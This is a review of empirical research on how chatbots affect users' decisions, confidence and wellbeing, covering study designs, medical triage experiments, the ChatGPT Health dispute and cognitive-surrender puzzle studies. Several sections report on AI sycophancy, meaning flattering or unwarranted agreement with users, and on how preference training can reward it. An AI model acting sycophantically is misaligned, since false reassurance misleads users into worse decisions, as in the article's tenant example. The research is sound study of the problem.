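# How conversational AI affects users' decisions and psychological state: the empirical findings

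## What is measured when people use chatbots

A chatbot is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It answers in ordinary language over several turns. People ask chatbots about symptoms, legal letters, work decisions and family quarrels, and talk to them when they are lonely. Researchers have begun to measure how these conversations affect users.

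Some researchers measure decision quality, or how well a person's final choice matches a correct answer or an expert standard. Others measure user state, meaning the person's beliefs, confidence, mood, loneliness, dependence and ability to judge. One can improve without the other, so neither is a reliable sign of the other.

Measures of mood and satisfaction can miss harm to a user's decisions. Suppose a tenant gets a letter from her landlord's lawyer on a Friday evening. She correctly thinks she has seven days to reply, but she rates her certainty at only 40 out of 100 and cannot sleep. A chatbot warmly tells her that such letters are usually a formality and can wait. She is now 90 out of 100 certain that she can wait, sleeps well and misses the deadline. A blunter answer might have left her frightened but led her to reply on time. On Saturday morning, a mood questionnaire and a satisfaction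 rating would both show an improvement. Only someone who checked her decision to wait against the law would find the harm.

### Three scores and two kinds of error

Researchers need three scores on the same tasks to tell whether a chatbot helps people decide: the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. Suppose people alone get 60 of 100 questions right, the model alone gets 85, and people using the model get 75. People using the model get 15 more right than people alone, but 10 fewer than if they had copied the model's answers unread. A study that reports only the first comparison will show the improvement but miss the shortfall.

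In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone use "augmentation" for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the pair does better than either would alone. They pooled experiments from 420 papers and found augmentation on average but no synergy. The synergy finding rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. However, the same researchers had found the same pattern with mostly older systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). In medicine, the gap between model and user is wide when members of the public use a chatbot to judge symptoms.

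In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected all three scores for 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. They tested people with the chatbot in two ways. Some participants answered alone first and then again with the chatbot, so each person's results could be compared with their own. Others used the chatbot from the start, and the researchers compared them with different people who had answered unaided. The answer-first method isolates the chatbot's contribution more precisely, but it is less realistic, since someone who has already committed to an answer may use the chatbot differently.

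Totals do not distinguish between two kinds of mistake, overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | underreliance | appropriate self-reliance |

The table counts people as overreliant if they already held the same wrong answer as the AI, even though the AI changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, which lets researchers see who switched. Chatbot conversations are also harder to fit into the table. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot may argue for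 both options or give a sound recommendation for a bad reason, and that a user may accept the argument but reject the conclusion. They propose judging reliance by whether the user reached the desired outcome.

Overreliance is a behavior, and its causes vary. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer without forming or checking one's own. People in a hurry may also follow advice they do not much trust.

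### What each study design can show

Single-session experiments are the quickest to run. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to guess a rule about numbers with help from GPT-5.1-Chat, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. An experiment like this can show that a chatbot's behaviour changed people's beliefs or choices, but not whether the change lasts a week.

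A study lasting minutes is too short to show changes in loneliness or emotional dependence (needing the chatbot for comfort or company, which researchers measure by questionnaire). *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that several widely reported harms developed over many interactions rather than in a single response. A trial lasting weeks can detect slow change by assigning people to a pattern of use and measuring them before, during and after, but some participants drop out or ignore their instructions.

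In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals but don't assign how much anyone uses a chatbot. The survey might show that heavy chatbot users in March are lonelier in June. The chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have started using it because they were already becoming lonely, or a divorce may explain both. Repeated measurement narrows the possible explanations but doesn't establish which is right.

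Conversation logs are valuable because they record unstaged conversations. They show what users and chatbots write and how a conversation changes over fifty messages. But they don't show what happens outside the chat. If a tenant thanked a chatbot and then missed a deadline, the log would show her thanks but not the missed deadline.

Case reports follow one person in detail, often after something has gone badly wrong. They can establish that a harm occurs and roughly the order of events, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. They are still necessary because experiments can easily miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, an experiment with 500 people has about a 95% chance of including no cases.

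### Groups, measures and effect sizes

Researchers assign people to chatbots at random so that they can tell what caused a difference in outcomes. If people choose their own chatbot, anxious people may pick the gentler one, and the groups differ from the start. Random assignment balances anxiety, age and everything else across the groups, apart from chance differences, but the groups can become unbalanced again if people drop out. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 16.1% of one group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of another, and a gap like that can have this effect.

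The result depends on the comparison group. An experiment can compare chatbot users with people who have no chatbot, to test whether using one is worthwhile at all, or with people who have a search engine, to test whether a chatbot is better than a tool they already use. Studies of sycophancy need finer comparisons. Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement with or flattery of the user, and social sycophancy is affirming the user's actions, views or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. If users of an agreeable chatbot end up more certain than users of one that argues back, the agreeable one may have raised their certainty or the argumentative one may have lowered it. A neutral condition, in which the chatbot neither affirms nor challenges the user, can distinguish these effects. Batista and Griffiths ran five groups, including one that used GPT-5.1-Chat with no instructions beyond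 running the task, which is the closest of the five to the product people ordinarily use.

Mood and loneliness are hard to measure except by asking people. Reliance can be observed in behaviour, and self-report is a poor substitute for observing it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites earlier work in which trust stayed level while reliance rose. In the paper's own experiment, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers measured the change in ranking separately from participants' opinions of the AI. They chose stocks with no objectively correct order, so movement towards the AI's ranking measures influence but not decision quality.

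A study with many measures can also find an effect by chance. With twenty independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They may still depart from the plan, but readers can see where. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, disclosed that they had kept partial data from people who did not finish and had replaced one statistical test with another.

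Researchers often express the size of a difference as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose an experiment with 50 people per group finds that average confidence is 72 out of 100 after an agreeable chatbot and 64 in the neutral condition. If the standard deviation in both groups is 20, d is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4.

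d = (72 − 64) / 20 = 0.4

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If confidence follows a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that about 66% of the agreeable group is above the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With only 50 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 500 per group, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.5. Vaccaro and colleagues report Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. With 50 people per group, the correction changes 0.400 to 0.397.

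The conventional labels for d (small, medium and large) can mislead, because d depends on how much people in the sample vary. An eight-point difference gives a d of 0.4 when the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.8 when it is 10. The size of d also doesn't show how important an effect is, since a small change in whether people call an ambulance matters more than a large change in how clever they feel.

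### Where sycophancy and automation bias come from

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this preference model scores highly. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters like to hear that they are right, it rewards the chatbot for agreeing.

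*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected for training models on human preferences. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a formal condition, which is that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

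Human approval ratings now seem to explain only part of chatbots' sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every pretrained model tested deferred to claims in the user's question, while the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects arose mostly in later training. Human approval may still have influenced Yang and colleagues' models indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of their fine-tuning data. Outsiders cannot repeat the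 stage-by-stage test on the big commercial chatbots because the developers do not publish the intermediate versions.

Research on automation bias is much older than chatbots and began with people whose job was to monitor machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants that mostly ran themselves. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour, and that manual skill fades without use. Yet the operator must take over when something unusual goes wrong.

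*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced events and some without. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these omission errors. Commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of six false directives, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. The group with the aid still did better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

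Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours following a faulty navigation system before it ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Skitka's students had accurate gauges to look at, while the tenant with the lawyer's letter had only the chatbot's text.

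### Outputs and users

Chatbot safety testing has relied mainly on model-only tests, which score a model's outputs without a human user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes them as largely tests of isolated prompts and responses, and *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes them for typically assessing what a model says and not how it influences the user. Many of these tests use people as raters, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that raters serve as measuring instruments and that nobody checks how the model affected them. Human-subject tests measure what happens to people who use the model.

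A rater who knew housing law could have spotted the error by the tenant's chatbot from the transcript alone. But suppose the chatbot had said, correctly, that no eviction can happen before a court hearing, and the tenant had concluded by herself that the letter could wait. Every sentence in the transcript would then be true. A careful evaluator might still foresee the misreading, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) includes safety criteria that cover how a user's interpretation, action or inaction could lead to harm even when the answer is accurate. However, the evaluator is predicting how a person will respond, and may expect harm that doesn't happen or miss harm that does. Testing these predictions requires measuring both users and outputs in the same conversations, which would show whether, and how well, a safety evaluation of outputs alone can detect changes in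 users.

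## Members of the public judging symptoms with a chatbot

In a March 2026 survey by the health policy organisation KFF, 32% of American adults said they had consulted AI about their health in the previous twelve months (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people judge how urgently a symptom needs care, which clinicians call triage. *Nature Medicine* published the experiment in February 2026, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024.

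The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

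The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with no help. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 600 times each.

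| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

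On their own, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing care and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group succeeded more than 40% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

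The choice of care matters more to a patient than the best-known result, the fall from 95% to under 35%. The gap in choice of care is much smaller, about 12 percentage points on average, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models alone were wrong about the level of care in 44% of cases, so even people who followed their answers exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

Participants' opinions of the technology did not reliably reflect how much it had helped them. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although their choices had been no better.

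### From the first message to the final choice

In one scenario, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives the messages that two participants sent to GPT-4o.

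One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted. A second participant reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room. The first participant had left out the most important fact, the sudden onset, and GPT-4o did not ask how the headache began. A doctor would normally ask, because patients often don't know which details matter.

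Omissions like this were common. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

The chatbots also made both good and bad suggestions. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. One chatbot focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the case. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation, although the participants were in Britain.

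Users then had to choose among these suggestions. They named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the chatbot's list at random. In the transcripts the researchers read, two users seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One held back some symptoms to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and guided it to the right answer.

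Users can choose the wrong level of care even when the chatbot suggests a relevant condition. In the paper's illustration of the headache scenario, the user writes that their head really hurts, the chatbot raises the possibility of meningitis, and the user chooses urgent primary care because of it. Meningitis is on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the user is scored as having named a relevant condition, but the correct choice was emergency care.

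The table shows roughly where most of the information was lost. Averaged over the three models, the chatbot named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below the 95% it reached when given the full scenario. The share of users who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. Some of this second drop may come from the scoring, because an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and users named fewer conditions than the chatbots did.

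It is hard to know whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants. Patients can feel where it hurts and don't have to pick the relevant symptoms out of a page of text, and they have more at stake than someone paid £2.25 to take part. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have to describe their symptoms without a written account to draw on.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

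Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues scored each model on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well the model's users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The comparison is coarse because some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six), which makes the scores for those conditions noisy.

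Having another model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers reran the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, telling it to use simple language and to pretend it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, picking the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

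The simulation overestimated how well real users would do and barely predicted which scenarios would give them the most trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on level of care, real users of the same model scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release.

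Studies outside medicine have found similar problems. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the AI agents' measured success rate by up to nine points. The simulations underestimated the agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and they were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

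Using better models to simulate users may not make the simulations more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

### Would newer models do better?

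All three models in the experiment are out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the tested model, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions matter most here, because asking how the headache began might have led the first participant to the right answer.

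Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the models already had the medical knowledge and that the problem was their interaction with people. The models alone named conditions correctly about 95% of the time, which supports his explanation. But they chose the right care only 56% of the time, so his explanation is weaker there and a better model could help a lot. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

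Tests without users give mixed results for the newer models. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, published in February 2026, compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases that reveal information in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models recognised this only 33.5% of the time, even with extra prompting.

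Good questions can help a great deal with diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Google researchers have built a prototype that asks four to ten clarifying questions before answering a question about symptoms. But *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which describes their work, is based on interviews with 33 people and was not designed to measure whether they made better decisions.

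No published study seems to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with a 2026 model, which would be the most direct way to settle the matter. The nearest equivalent is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people. According to the summary on Syfrah, participants made a first guess about a case and then used either a search engine or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers planned to compare participants' results with those of doctors and of the model alone. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

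Two more recent studies involved real patients but measured other things. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people with an upcoming appointment prepared for it using either a purpose-built AI or a chatbot with minimal instructions, between November 2025 and May 2026. They had already decided to see a clinician, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would have directed them to the right care. In the other study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds but corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). That study had no comparison group, and its patients were supervised, unlike people using a chatbot at home.

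### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. No patients or other users took part. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

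The 52% figure is based on only the four of the 60 descriptions that were unambiguous emergencies. These described a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin), each with and without test results. Of the 64 responses, 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health's response identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it. In a supplementary test with better-known emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

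According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it had built the product for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The test prevented follow-up questions by telling the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for clarification.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format affected the results. In their first study, which used new scenarios, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. The researchers initially concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance.

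They then ran Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 descriptions through six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and withdrew that general conclusion.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All 60 cases: acceptable answers | Four emergencies: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without answer instructions | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
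| Rewritten in a patient's words | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the exam-style format gave the lowest rate of under-triage. The free-text answers did worse partly because of the scoring. The models typically advised the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a home blood test came back high. The four-letter scale has nothing between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the AI judges put this advice in the less urgent category. A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, and often disagreed with the original study about the right level of care.

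The replication makes it hard to treat 52% as a general rate at which AI misses emergencies. But it does not show that ChatGPT Health reliably recognizes them, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested several companies' underlying models, not the product. It also does not settle one of the original study's more worrying findings, which did not depend on the letters. When a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions of the case, but in none of them after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

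Both sides make assumptions about people they did not test. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would fare worse because they under-report symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a conversation would let the chatbot get the missing facts before it makes a recommendation. The 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read offer some support for both views, since fewer than half of the users who began with an incomplete message added anything later. Neither the Ramaswamy study nor the Fraile Navarro study shows what a frightened person without a glucose meter would do when told to go to hospital if their glucose is high. OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT to users across the United States on July 23, 2026, and users can choose to connect their medical records.

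### The same gap in other tasks

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on other tasks, mostly with older AI systems. On average, people using AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that a person and an AI working together outperformed either one alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the AI can tell which of its suggestions to ignore. Most members of the public can't do this with a list of possible diagnoses. Bean and colleagues cite research in which physicians also did worse with a model than the model did alone.

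In their October 2026 update, which covers generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found a shortfall, this time of 0.35. Before that, it had seemed possible that the shortfall was disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023.

In the updated meta-analysis, people using AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 on average, and by more when the AI was better than the people at the task. Bean and colleagues' participants did no better than the control group, even though the AI was better than they were, at least at naming conditions. One likely reason is that the control group had search engines and the National Health Service website, whereas the meta-analysis compares people using AI with people working alone.

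The choice of participants may also have mattered. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, benefited less from AI than other people did. Bean and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. If crowdworkers put less effort into the conversation, patients worried about their own symptoms might get more out of a chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons are exploratory, since experiments with crowdworkers may differ from the others in many ways.

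## Relying on an assistant that is sometimes wrong

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, errors could arise anywhere between the user's first message and the final choice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied only the last step, how people use an answer once they have it. They gave people short puzzles that contained all the necessary information, along with a chatbot secretly set to answer some correctly and others incorrectly.

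They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. The puzzles were reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. The best-known item in the original test goes like this:

*A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?*

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking a proposed answer is easier than finding the right one, because it takes only a moment's arithmetic.

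Participants could open the chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It replied as usual on any other subject. Participants could ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, it matters less that GPT-4o dates from 2024 and that newer models make fewer of them. People might still react differently to a newer model's explanations.

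### Accuracy and confidence

In Study 1, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 worked on them with the chatbot available. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. The chatbot group's averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

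The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and the researchers did not ask participants for an answer before the chat. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents therefore counts as having followed the chatbot.

When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than among people working alone, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it (14.3 divided by 0.528). On this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the people who followed a wrong answer would have missed the puzzle anyway. The other third missed it because of the chatbot, which is still a large effect for a few lines of text.

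People with the chatbot were also more confident. At the end of Study 1, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, although their overall accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Participants who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave describes people misled in this way as "confidently wrong".

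Study 3 measured confidence after every puzzle and found a similar result. Confidence averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. People were still more often correct on the answers they felt surer of. The chatbot in these experiments supplied answers, so the results don't show whether a chatbot that agreed with what a person already believed would have the same effect.

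### How accurate the chatbot has to be

A chatbot that is wrong half the time sounds worse than useless, but in Study 1 it raised average accuracy. The results can be used to estimate how often it had to be right for people to break even. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access to it should score 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) on average. They break even when this equals the score of people working alone:

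71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

39.5p = 14.3

p ≈ 0.36

Access to the chatbot helped as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right about half the time, so participants' accuracy averaged about 51%. The threshold is low because a right answer raised accuracy by 25 points, while a wrong one lowered it by only 14. Wrong answers did less damage because many people would have been wrong anyway.

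The calculation assumes that people rely on the chatbot equally whatever its accuracy, which is unlikely when accuracy is far from 50%. People who often caught its mistakes might stop asking. People who found it nearly always right might ask more often and check less, which would make its rare mistakes more damaging. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. That is reasonable for puzzles, but sending someone with a brain haemorrhage to bed is much worse than sending someone with a migraine to hospital.

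### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The other two studies changed the conditions. Everyone had the chatbot for six puzzles and worked alone on one, placed at random.

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. The time limit lowered accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, and on puzzles with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%. Accuracy was therefore about 5 points higher with the chatbot available when there was no limit, and about 6 points higher when there was one. Participants with the limit showed little sign of relying on the chatbot more, contrary to what Shaw and Nave had expected. They opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for participants with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers about as often.

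Time pressure made it harder to recover from a bad answer. In an analysis that pooled the three studies, when people under time pressure got a wrong answer from the chatbot, they rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer.

Study 3 tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

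The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. The money gave people a reason to check the chatbot, and the feedback let them discover that it was unreliable. Greater effort probably explains part of the improvement, because the same group also did much better on the puzzle they solved alone.

Repeating the break-even calculation for Study 3 gives a less favourable result for the careful group.

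| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with rewards and feedback had the highest scores in every column, but a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them. They averaged 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it. They could solve more puzzles themselves, so a wrong answer from the chatbot was more likely to replace a correct one of their own. The better people are at a task, the more accurate a chatbot must be to be worth consulting. This general point doesn't depend on the exact 53% figure, which is imprecise because each person in Study 3 solved only one puzzle alone.

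### Is "surrender" the right word?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender (adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny) from cognitive offloading (delegating part of a task but still thinking about it, as when using a calculator). They measured both using puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Following the wrong answer counted as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

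This method infers how people thought from what they answered. Someone who works out an answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, then asks the chatbot to check it and gets the same wrong answer, falls into the surrender category despite having thought the problem through first. The method also can't classify people who received a right answer, since careful and careless users would both have accepted it.

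Study 3 is better evidence that people were failing to check the chatbot's answers. When a reward gave them a reason to look more closely, they rejected about twice as many wrong answers, so many of them probably could have caught the mistakes without it. Even with the reward, they followed the chatbot 57.9% of the time when it was wrong.

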